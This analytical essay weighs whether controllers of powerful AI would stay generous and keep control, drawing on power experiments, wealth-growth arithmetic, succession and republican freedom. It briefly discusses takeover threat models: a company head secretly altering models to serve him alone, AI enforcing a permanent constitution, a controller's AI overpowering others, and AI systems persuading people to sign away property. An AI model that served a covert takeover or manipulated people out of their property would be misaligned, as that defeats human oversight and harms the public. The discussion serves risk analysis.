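People who already have a democracy may instead keep it, as Norwegians have. In one online exchange, a participant argued that oil hadn't made Norway more authoritarian and that the country would stay democratic even if resource income grew to 95 per cent of its economy. The participant added that the poorest tenth of Norwegians would then live better than the richest tenth of any large Western country today. Someone else replied that Congo and Nigeria were more typical of countries with resource wealth. The first participant answered that neither had been a rich democracy beforehand, and that Norway, the only rich democracy that became rich from resources, had stayed democratic.

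The answer about Congo and Nigeria is good. Evidence that oil helps autocrats survive doesn't show that it turns democracies into autocracies, and Ross finds conflicting research on the second claim. Some studies conclude that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few suggest it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers weaker ones.

One success is very little evidence, as the participant acknowledged. If someone began by considering every survival rate for such democracies from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, then after seeing Norway survive they should still give the next one a one-in-three chance of failing.

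Britain, the Netherlands and Australia also stayed democratic after finding oil or gas, but the income was small compared with the rest of their economies. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil hasn't fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, a poorer democracy that began production in December 2019. In late 2024 its government promised every adult citizen about $480, within a year of an election. But Guyana has had oil money for only a few years, and Venezuela is a reason for caution. Venezuela had been a democracy since 1958 and was one of Latin America's richest countries when oil income surged in the 1970s. Its democracy lasted another quarter of a century before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled it. Oil may not be to blame, since Venezuela was much poorer than Norway and its economy had been declining for two decades before Chávez won. Masi and Ricciuti's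 *Oil discoveries and democracy* likewise finds that oil affects democracy differently in different countries.

None of these democracies has come close to the 95 per cent in the participant's example. Norway's government could not fund or staff its hospitals if Norwegians stopped working. It has shared its oil money well for half a century, but it has needed its people's taxes and labour throughout that time.

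## Whether generous controllers stay generous and stay in control

Norwegians have voted out many governments since 1969, and each new one has kept sharing the oil money because the same voters could remove it too. People living on a controller's goodwill would have no way to remove that controller, so the optimistic case depends on several more assumptions. Enough controllers have to be kind, even though they won a contest for control, and power must not change them. They have to be able to keep giving while less generous rivals grow. When they die or lose interest, someone equally kind has to take over.

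### How many controllers have to be generous

Suppose ten people end up controlling powerful AI, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of being generous. If any one of them can supply the whole world, there is a 97 per cent chance that somebody will. But if each supplies only the population he rules, about 30 per cent of people get help on average, and the chance that everyone does is about six in a million. With a single world ruler, there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone gets help; otherwise nobody does.

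The 97 per cent figure also depends on each controller's character being independent of the others'. It may not be, because they all came through the same contest. Suppose the contest is equally likely to favour kind people, giving each winner a 55 per cent chance of being generous, or ruthless ones, giving each a 5 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent, but the chance that at least one winner is generous falls to 70 per cent.

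Today's world is closer to separate populations, since governments decide what crosses their borders. North Korea accepted food aid during its 1990s famine but restricted where foreign staff could go, and Médecins Sans Frontières left in 1998 because it couldn't make sure its help reached the hungriest people. A single power could also come to dominate. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that one country or alliance is likely to become far stronger than all the others, because a small lead in AI could quickly turn into a decisive one.

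If there are several rulers, a lot depends on whether the ungenerous ones let others help their subjects. In the example with ten controllers, if half of the ungenerous ones would allow it, the average share of people who get help rises from 30 to about 64 per cent. A ruler who merely neglects his people has little reason to stop someone else from feeding them or taking them in, but one who keeps people obedient by threatening to cut them off has a strong reason, since outside help would free them from him. So generosity from abroad could most easily reach the people whose rulers merely neglect them.

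A generous controller might also buy access. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people with different values could gain enormously by trading, because a minority who care a great deal about something can pay a majority who hardly mind either way. It also warns that someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat them to extract money from someone who does. A callous ruler could extract money from generous controllers by threatening to mistreat his own subjects. The kindest controllers would have the most to lose, because one who would give up only a millionth of his wealth for strangers isn't worth blackmailing.

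Generous controllers might wait for one another too. Suppose each of them wants people fed but doesn't mind who pays, and that the cost *c* of feeding them is a tenth of what it is worth to him, *v*. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If *n* controllers can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody pays is

(*c*/*v*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1)

With two generous controllers, the chance that nobody provides is 1 per cent. With ten it is nearly 8 per cent, because each relies more on the others. If the cost falls to a millionth of the value, the chance becomes negligible, so waiting is a danger mainly while provision is still expensive. Anyone who enjoys giving for its own sake won't wait at all, and controllers who can talk to one another could agree to share the cost.

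Having more controllers isn't safer in every respect. In one online discussion, a participant worried that if even one controller in a thousand lost control of his AI, that AI might overpower all the rest. If a thousand controllers each had an independent 0.1 per cent risk of losing control, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent.

### Who wins control

The 30 per cent in these examples is arbitrary, and the true figure depends partly on what sort of person wins. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. The paper focuses on four overlapping traits, which are Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's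 pain). People with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, partly because many crave power and partly because the traits may help them get it.

Suppose that one person in 100 is dangerously malevolent, and that such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to win control. About 9 per cent of controllers would then be malevolent. With a single world ruler, there would be a 9 per cent chance that everyone lives under a malevolent one. With ten rulers, there would be a 62 per cent chance that at least one is malevolent, but on average only 9 per cent of people would live under such a ruler.

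Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, which would make the link between malevolence and harm seem stronger than it is. They also list Lee Kuan Yew, Mikhail Gorbachev and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius among autocrats who governed fairly well. Dangerous people are still difficult to recognise in advance, because psychologists mostly measure malevolent traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann point out that many dictators successfully posed as selfless visionaries. An AI company founder's promise to benefit humanity is therefore weak evidence of his character until he has given something up to keep it.

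Rose Hadshar, replying to the four-step argument, found all its steps plausible but suspected that the contest for wealth and power would screen out some kinds of altruist beforehand, such as those who refuse to copy whatever tactics work for their rivals. That would probably leave fewer scrupulous controllers, but not necessarily fewer generous ones. Andrew Carnegie's steel company broke a strike over pay at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892 with the help of armed guards and the state militia, and he later gave away about nine-tenths of his fortune.

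How someone wins control probably matters more than how hard the contest is. Secretly seizing control selects for ruthlessness much more strongly than winning customers does. In one online exchange, a participant argued that for the head of an AI company to make its systems secretly serve him alone, he would have to replace his safety researchers with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then alter every important model over several months without anyone informing the government. He would be risking prison when he could simply have become a trillionaire. Others replied that Stalin had managed to fill key posts with loyal people, and that a whole company might go along with such a plan if it shared the gains. If the first participant is right, such takeovers are unlikely, but anyone who succeeded would be about the worst person for everybody else to depend on.

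Controllers who answer to shareholders or voters face a different kind of selection. In the experiment in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups of 18 players elected six representatives, who decided how much to contribute in a game where everyone gains from cooperation but each side does better if the others contribute. After the first game, the representatives voters re-elected had contributed less than those they voted out. After the second, there was only a tendency in that direction. Players who had pledged to be fair mostly voted for fair candidates, and selfish players mostly voted for selfish ones. This is a small laboratory game, but it suggests why an AI company's shareholders might want a leader who is kind to them but stingy with outsiders.

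### What power does to people

A controller who is kind when he wins power might become less kind because he has it. *Out of Control!?* cites studies in which people who felt powerful focused more on their selfish impulses, empathised less with others and paid less attention to social norms. It also describes a later view that power makes people act more strongly on the dispositions they already have. In one experiment, powerful people behaved worse when thinking of themselves as individuals than as members of a group. If power only amplifies character, a kind controller may stay kind, and it matters even more who gains control.

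One of the better experiments is less reassuring. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (cited by Althaus and Baumann) gave some participants real money to divide between themselves and their followers. These leaders could take more for themselves by making the group as a whole poorer, and they did so more often when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. In a second study, honest people behaved better than others at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

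Other experiments have found no such effect. *When those who know do share* describes five, with 1,305 participants in total, that randomly assigned people high or low power and then measured how readily they shared information. The last two, with 323 and 547 people, were larger repeats of the third. Working towards a group goal made people share more, but having power didn't make them share less. People usually give up less by sharing information than by sharing money, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

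Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, found that arousing people's desire for power could make them more generous. They showed 140 participants 20 minutes of either *The Experiment*, a drama about a mock prison, or *Beautiful China*, a documentary, and then asked them to divide some money with a girl in need. Participants gave more if the drama had aroused their desire for power, but this depended on whether the experimenter was watching. People who want power have much more reason to look generous than someone who already has it and can't lose it.

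The best-known study of power has held up badly. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students at Stanford to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and he ended the study after six days because the guards had become abusive. Recordings that emerged much later showed his staff urging a guard to be tougher. When Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC in 2001, their guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

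A rival explanation is that power distorts what people know without changing their values. In the discussion of Hadshar's notes, one participant argued that rulers go wrong because their subordinates have a strong incentive to flatter them and hide bad news. A ruler who is told that everyone is well fed may give too little without having become less kind. The participant thought this problem would disappear if AI systems reported honestly, and that seizures of power might then turn out less badly than people fear.

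This is probably partly true, since famines have got worse when officials were afraid to report them. But the leaders in Bendahan's study knew exactly what everyone would receive, and power still made them greedier. Honest AI would also help only a controller who wanted to hear the truth. One who preferred praise could have an AI that flattered them more skilfully than any person could.

These experiments lasted minutes or days and involved small sums, so they can't show what happens to someone who controls much of the world for decades. Together they suggest that power makes some people moderately more selfish. If a controller needed to give up only a millionth of his wealth, even a large drop in generosity might leave him willing to give that much. A drop would be more serious in the early years, when provision still costs several per cent of output.

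### Whether givers fall behind savers

A controller who stays generous could still lose the means to give. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who started out richest and saved the most. Once extra capital no longer needs extra workers, savers' returns stay high even as they accumulate more.

Savers also have to take the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel refer to the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that gives the highest long-run growth rate. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning. If he stakes a fifth of his money each time, it typically grows by 2 per cent a round. If he stakes half, it typically shrinks by 3 per cent a round, even though every bet is in his favour. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who stay close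 to the Kelly rule end up owning almost everything in the long run.

Giving money away slows a fortune's growth just as saving less does, so an owner who gives away about 1 per cent of his fortune each year falls well behind a rival who gives nothing. But if both start with equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year before gifts, the giver's still grows about 5,500-fold in a century, to about 40 per cent of his rival's, and his yearly gift grows just as much. Trammell and Patel expect larger investors to earn higher returns, which would widen the gap. If the giver's smaller fortune earned half a percentage point less each year, it would end up at about 25 per cent of his rival's.

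The loss depends on what fraction of his returns he gives away and how much the economy grows. The table assumes that both fortunes start equal and earn the same return, and that the rival reinvests everything.

| Part of his returns that the giver gives away | Giver's fortune compared with his rival's, after the rival's has grown 100-fold | After the rival's has grown million-fold |
|---|---|---|
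| 0.1 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 63 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

A giver can avoid this decline by giving a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed share. Suppose he owns a tenth of the world's wealth after 100-fold growth and supports everyone on Earth at today's average income. That costs 1 per cent of world income, or a tenth of his own. If the cost never rises, he can set aside a tenth of his fortune to pay it indefinitely. The rest will grow as fast as his rival's fortune, so he never falls more than 10 per cent behind. Keeping everyone at today's standard is therefore easy to sustain, but a giver who lets recipients share in growth keeps falling further behind his rivals.

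A generous controller may be able to keep providing for people even if his share of the world's wealth shrinks. If his property is secure and the things people need keep getting cheaper, he can supply them whether he owns a tenth of the world or a thousandth. But his share matters when he has to outbid rivals for something scarce. For example, if land for homes and food costs a constant 5 per cent of world output, a giver whose share of output falls below that can't pay for it all. His share also matters if a richer rival can buy a larger army, or if he fears that one might.

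Companies can drop a commitment for fear of falling behind, even if nobody in them has become less kind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its voluntary pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised pledge, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

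Patience might instead favour altruists. Forethought suggests that people who care about future generations will save more than people who want to enjoy their money now, so altruists could come to own more of the world over time. But many patient people aren't altruists. Some want to live for thousands of years, and others are devoted to an ideology. The altruists who grew richer would also be the ones who kept putting off their gifts, which wouldn't help people who need food this year. Trammell and Patel mention that a law could weaken the savers' advantage by making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. If gifts counted as spending, generous owners would lose much less of their share of wealth to savers.

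### Whether a giver's property stays his

These calculations assume that people keep what they own now. In July 2015 the Saudi investor Prince Alwaleed bin Talal promised his entire fortune, then $32 billion, to charity. In November 2017 the Saudi government detained him and many other rich Saudis in a Riyadh hotel. His fortune, one of the largest in the world, did not protect him, because the crown prince commanded the guards. The government released him almost three months later, after a settlement whose terms remain confidential.

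Sceptics think that AI would put most owners in Alwaleed's position. One participant in an online exchange argued that property rights always depend on somebody's force, and compared rich owners without an army to the Aztecs, whose gold the Spanish took. If AI systems held the power, they might respect one another's property but not people's, or they might persuade people to sign their property away in legal contracts.

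Another participant thought property could survive if companies train AI to behave like a good employee, who serves customers, obeys the law and answers to a board. The people running AI companies and governments are mostly rich and have reason to preserve the existing order, and events might move too fast for anyone to organise a revolution. A third replied that new technology often helps new elites replace old ones, as industrialists displaced landed aristocrats. The aristocrats mostly kept their estates, at least in Britain, but these came to matter less.

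Something similar could happen to human owners without any theft. A commenter on the essay by Trammell and Patel expects most capital to end up belonging to AI systems. When technology changes quickly, the most valuable assets are new kinds that existing owners don't yet hold, and the AI systems would know much more than people about which ones to buy. Generous owners would then hold a negligible part of the economy even if they kept every share they have. As with slow saving, this would hurt recipients only if the price of what they need rose with the economy, or if the new owners could take the human owners' remaining wealth by force.

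Property is safest where defending it takes far fewer resources than attacking it. Forethought suggests that distant star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely against stronger rivals. Controllers who gave wealth away would then be safe even if their rivals were many times larger. But castles and trenches also once gave defenders an advantage, and new weapons eventually removed it.

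### Heirs, foundations and rulers who don't die

An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the controller loses his goodwill, another 1 per cent chance that he loses control, and another that an unkind successor replaces him, the chance of lasting a century falls to about 5 per cent.

Generous rule could return after it ends, but it may be more likely to end than to return. A ruler who tolerates opposition is easier to replace than one who doesn't. Suppose generous rule has a 1 per cent chance each year of giving way to ungenerous rule, while ungenerous rule has only a 0.25 per cent chance of giving way to generous rule, because its rulers defend it harder. In the long run, people would live under generous rule a fifth of the time.

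Rome had a series of good rulers in the second century. Four emperors in succession had no surviving son and passed power to a man they had adopted. The last of those adopted heirs, Marcus Aurelius, left power to his own son, Commodus, whose reign became notorious for cruelty and extravagance and ended with his murder in 192. A ruler's successor matters most when nobody can restrain him. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, whose study Althaus and Baumann cite, examined countries whose leaders had died in office of illness or accidents. Economic growth tended to change after the deaths of autocrats, but not those of democratic leaders.

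Private fortunes have traditionally ended when an heir spent them. Trammell and Patel think this will become rarer, because someone who squanders a fortune in an automated economy can't earn it back by working, and neither can his children. They expect families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital quickly. Such a trust would hold heirs to the founder's plan for the money, whether that was to give it away or to keep it in the family.

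Foundations can change direction after their founders die. The Ford Foundation, which Henry Ford and his son Edsel set up in 1936, at first gave mostly to institutions in Michigan. After both men died, it became an international organisation, and in 1976 Henry Ford's grandson resigned from its board, complaining that it had lost touch with the capitalism that funded it. Poor people in India probably gained from the change. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, moved away from sharing benefits widely when it gave up its right to profits above the cap on investors' returns.

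Autocrats have found it just as hard to bind their successors. General Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir in 1969 and expected him to preserve the dictatorship, but after Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped dismantle it. AI might have given Franco more control. Forethought describes how a dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it command of automated police and soldiers, and keep copies of it in many places. If later versions drifted from their original purpose, officials could reload the first version and have it check them.

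A generous founder could use the same method to guarantee everyone an income, which might protect people better than his heirs' goodwill would. He would need to be sure that the AI shared his aims, and to decide in advance who counts as a person and how payments should change with prices and needs. If he made a mistake, nobody could correct it. A founder who wanted to exclude foreigners or punish dissenters could make those policies just as permanent.

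Rulers might also live indefinitely, which would remove the problem of succession but not the risk that they change their minds. Forethought imagines a Stalin who lives on as a computer program and fills the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. People might eventually be able to edit their own desires too, which would let a kind controller make his kindness permanent but also let a fanatic make himself immune to evidence. Controllers who could design their subjects might not need goodwill or force, since they could create people who were content with whatever they got.

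A government's yearly risk of collapse may fall over time, because rulers can use each period in power to prepare for the next. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years, a 5 per cent chance in the next 20, a 2.5 per cent chance in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is then about 81 per cent. If the yearly risk stayed constant, however small, the government's chance of surviving would approach zero over time.

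*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill's earlier claims about AI and permanent values, doubts that any single power will take over. It adds that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. The doubt about a takeover is reasonable, but competition that distant wouldn't help someone who depends on a controller, since an arrangement lasting 200 years would determine her whole life and her grandchildren's.

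### Whether reflection would make controllers kinder

Some optimists expect controllers to become morally better over time. A controller with superintelligent advisers could examine his moral beliefs more carefully than any philosopher has, and might conclude that he ought to help everyone. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of discovering and pursuing what is truly valuable.

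Forethought doubts that better advice would bring people into agreement. It would correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, but people who start from different values and trust different ways of reasoning could end up further apart than they are now. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but can be far apart after 100 miles.

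A controller may also not want to follow ethical advice. Someone buying a birthday present for his partner might suspect that, after long ethical reflection, he would conclude that he should give the money to strangers, but still buy the present. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are wrong. If believing that something is right makes people want to do it, a selfish controller has a reason to avoid finding out what is right. Otherwise, he can find out and still act as he did before.

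Much of the pressure that changes people's morals comes from outside. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A controller who needs nobody's cooperation wouldn't face such pressure and would never have to listen to opponents. Wealth also hasn't reliably made people more generous. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what they would earn at a 5 per cent return.

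These arguments are stronger against the view Forethought is criticizing than against the optimists' view that controllers will provide for everyone. The essay is about whether people would agree closely enough to create something near the best possible future, which might require them to agree about which experiences matter most and how to weigh them. Providing for everyone requires far less agreement. Nearly every moral tradition condemns letting people starve when feeding them costs almost nothing, so controllers could reach very different conclusions on reflection and still keep providing for everyone.

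But reflection could also turn a kind controller against providing for people. He might come to believe that only pleasure matters, and that the land and energy that support one person could run thousands of blissful digital minds. He would then think it his duty to take even people's last few acres, whereas a merely selfish controller would have little reason to, since supporting those people would use almost none of his resources.

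## Whether material comfort is enough

Even if those who control powerful AI kept everyone fed, housed and healthy forever, some people would object to living at their mercy, however kind they were. Others would object to a few owners holding nearly all the resources, which might limit how long everyone else could live or how many people there could be.

### What the optimists are promising

Alexander's prediction covers only absolute living standards. He also fears coups and oligarchy, but wrote in Astral Codex Ten that those dangers have more to do with "democracy, freedom, inequality, and the meaning of life" than with poverty. Someone could therefore accept his calculations and still fear the future he predicts.

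*AI 2040* also treats comfort and power as separate aims. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes life in the scenario around 2036, when only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs but the citizen's dividend and very cheap goods more than meet everyone's material needs. He says no giant company is manipulating elections, however, because many companies in many countries have reached the same level of AI. Without that parity, people could receive the same dividend and have far less influence.

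According to a footnote to the scenario, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s and the average person's real wealth rises as much, partly because of the dividend. But if wealth keeps pace with output and the population barely changes, average wealth rises 200-fold with or without a dividend. The dividend matters because it affects how much of that wealth the typical person gets. In such an economy, half of 1 per cent of output would keep everyone at today's average income, while equal division would give each person 200 times as much.

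A growing economy doesn't guarantee comfort either. Alexander argued that nostalgia in China must be baseless because the economy had grown tenfold in 25 years. A reader replied that some government workers there had gone unpaid for over a year and that hospitals turned away people who couldn't pay. Alexander hadn't confirmed these claims, but he apologised and accepted that people's lives might get worse while their country gets much richer.

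### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997). One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices without having to take account of her interests or opinions. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give her an unwelcome order, but she does what she likes only because he lets her. On the rival view, which Pettit associates with Hobbes and Bentham, people are unfree only when somebody actually interferes with them, so this slave would be as free as anyone.

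A controller of powerful AI who supplies everyone's food and housing is in the position of a master. People might worry that the controller will stop being kind, or will use their dependence to control them.

Pettit's objection would stand even if the kindness were certain to last. Suppose a slave learns to charm a bad-tempered master so well that he never interferes with her again. If freedom depended only on how likely interference was, she would have made herself free by flattering him. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because she has improved her master's mood without changing her position. If her master were kind by nature, she wouldn't need to flatter him, but she would still need his permission to live as she likes. In the same way, people could thank a perfectly reliable controller of AI or plead with him, but they couldn't enforce any claim against him.

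The controller would also decide what counted as a benefit. He might be well-meaning and believe that the people of a village would be happier in a new city. Villagers who disagreed could try to persuade him, but they would have to move if they failed.

Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, two of Pettit's critics, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone could interfere. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but dislikes the idea and lives alone in a cave. It seems odd to say that his strength alone makes them unfree. Thomas Simpson goes further in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argues that in any democracy, enough citizens could band together to take away a minority's rights, so if that power alone were domination, nobody anywhere would be free.

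These are good objections to Pettit's general theory, but they apply less well to controllers of powerful AI. Citizens who want to oppress a minority have to organise first, and any of them can refuse to join in, whereas a controller with obedient machines needs nobody's agreement. The giant's neighbours also feed themselves, so he would have to attack them to harm them, but a controller could ruin people by ceasing to supply them.

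Dependence may still be much better than poverty. A hungry person should accept an income from a kind billionaire, and nothing in Pettit's account implies otherwise. Poor people often have masters already, such as an employer they can't afford to leave or a husband who controls the money. Pettit defended a basic income in 2007 partly because it would help people leave such masters, but he wanted it to be a secure right.

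Material comfort is a good reason to accept a controller's gift, but it doesn't justify letting him take it back. A controller rich enough to feed everyone could also afford to give people the power to enforce the payments. He might reasonably hesitate if he thought they would use that power to take much more, or to stop him from preventing a catastrophe, but then he would be asking them to trust his judgement as well as his kindness.

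### When a smaller share means a shorter life

People may keep wanting more years of life long after they have tired of extra mansions. The reader who wanted to stop people from selling their shares of space argued in July 2026 that this makes inequality in the *AI 2040* epilogue much worse than it looks. If medicine ends ageing, the supply of usable energy eventually limits how long someone can live. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Someone with one galaxy would therefore die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AI arrived.

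A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Trammell and Patel made the same argument with different numbers. If twenty people took 99 per cent of the universe, everyone else might live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. The commenter compared this to soldiers taking all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter, and argued that taking the universe seems less cruel only because both lifespans are too long to imagine.

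How much the difference matters depends on what else could kill people. Suppose someone has enough energy to live for *T* years but also runs a constant yearly risk *r* of dying in some other way. Their expected lifespan is approximately

(1 − e^(−*rT*)) ÷ *r* years

If people have a one-in-a-million risk of dying each year, they can expect to live about a million years, whether their energy would last for 100 billion years or 10 trillion. The larger supply makes a substantial difference only once the annual risk falls to around one in 100 billion. Expected lifespan would then be about 63 billion years with the smaller supply and 100 billion with the larger. Extra resources might matter sooner if people could also use them to protect against accidents, or if they wanted to think faster and so used more energy each year.

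The same commenter also argued that if others hold 99 per cent of all resources and don't use them to support happy lives, the rest of civilisation can be only a hundredth as large as it might have been. This argument relies on the disputed moral view that failing to create happy people is a loss even though nobody exists to suffer it, but it doesn't require anyone to survive for billions of years. If the owners filled their galaxies with happy people themselves, everyone else would lose control over the future, but its population wouldn't necessarily be smaller.

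Having a small share of the wealth can shorten people's lives even in a rich country. Poor people there rarely die of famine, but some die of homelessness or untreated illness. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1 per cent of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. Income doesn't explain the whole gap, since illness also makes people poor and poorer Americans smoke more. Yet the gap exists in a country that earlier generations would have thought extremely rich. After AI, very cheap medicine could close much of it, but not if the best treatments needed large amounts of something scarce.

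### A rich but permanent underclass

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, each person has a tradable claim to space, which one commenter under the AI Futures Project's forum announcement valued at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. The wealthy buy most of the claims, but even then nobody is poor by 2026 standards, and rules forbid slavery and torture.

The scenario accepts unequal holdings partly because it treats massive redistribution as politically unrealistic. It also raises the concern that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years of AI development competing for position. A plan that gives everyone something might reduce that temptation. A co-author explained on the forum that the epilogue was meant to give a concrete example of a possible solution, and that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to AI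 systems wise enough to solve them.

Another participant defended the arrangement as principled liberalism. Some people would use their part of space in ways others found wasteful or fanatical, but the alternative might be a war over whose values should rule everywhere. Europeans fought over religion for generations before discovering that tolerating one another worked better. This is a good argument for letting people use their shares as they like, but it doesn't explain why some should have thousands of times as much as others, since people with equal shares could tolerate one another too.

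Voluntary trade gives a better explanation. If someone would rather have a house by the sea than a galaxy they will never visit, stopping the sale seems to make them worse off. A commenter doubted that many people would sell, because there wouldn't be enough money on Earth to buy most of the tickets, but the price depends on how much people want to keep them. If the world's private wealth, now about $500 trillion, grew 200-fold and the rich spent half of it on nine-tenths of ten billion tickets, they could pay about $5.6 million for each. That is three and a half years of the scenario's $1.6 million annual dividend, so many people might refuse unless they needed money urgently.

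Mowshowitz doubts that people's property rights would survive, and *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the expectation that they will to a lack of imagination. But if they did survive, Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital*, he wouldn't mind one family owning galaxies while everyone else had $10 million a year and could enjoy it in peace. He expects that most small groups in control would redistribute something but would let nearly everything end up in a few hands.

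His condition about peace is hard to meet, because great wealth can buy political power. A commenter on the July 2026 reply argued that beyond a certain point, the rich pay for laws that make them richer, so inequality keeps growing. If so, the underclass might not stay comfortable. The reader who wrote the reply added that people who expect to keep whatever they own when AI arrives have a reason to grab as much as possible now and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. That would be a problem even for someone who doesn't object to inequality itself.

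Both sides would prefer the epilogue's world to most alternatives. The reader placed it among the best 5 per cent of expected outcomes, but objected to presenting its inequality as acceptable while people could still prevent it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supports the plan because powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". That surplus could satisfy everyone who wants a comfortable life, but not everyone who wants to live as long as possible or create as many descendants as possible, because those wants have no natural limit.

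### Envy and rank

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they meet every material desire. He suspects that much of the worry about ownership is about comparison, because people judge their lives by those of others. He thinks social media has made people feel poorer by showing them private jets and expensive restaurants.

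Alexander accepts that people might resent a neighbour who was permanently richer, with "a 20% bigger moon". He answers that wealth is only one kind of status. Jeff Bezos, Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton are admired for different things, and people could still seek admiration in many ways. Thompson similarly expects people to keep wanting human company and handmade things.

Mowshowitz cites a recent review in *Nature* that concluded that economic inequality doesn't by itself mean poor well-being or mental health. That is mildly reassuring, but it isn't evidence about a world where a few families own nearly everything and other people have no wages. Fame like Dolly Parton's also wouldn't give anyone a longer life or a vote on what the people who control the AI do.

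### Four standards

Someone could have an equal share of everything and still have no say in how others use theirs. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses using superintelligent surveillance to enforce property rights in space. Whoever wrote the instructions for that surveillance would have power over all the owners, including those with equal shares. People could also have a say without having equal shares, as citizens of unequal democracies do now.

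The table again assumes that controllers receive all income, the population stays the same size and today's average income is $17,000. As the economy grows, the share of output needed for survival and comfort shrinks, but the share needed for equality does not. Giving people a say in decisions has no fixed cost. Controllers might lose nothing, or voters might later take most of what they own.

| Standard | Share of output after 100-fold growth | After million-fold growth | What it asks of goodwill |
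|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: $1,000 a year each | 0.06 per cent | 0.000006 per cent | Enough concern to prevent mass death |
| Present comfort: $17,000 a year each | 1 per cent | 0.0001 per cent | Slight generosity that lasts |
| An equal share | Nearly 100 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | Willingness to keep no more than anyone else |
| A say in decisions | No fixed share | No fixed share | Willingness to give up sole control; after that, people can enforce their own claims |
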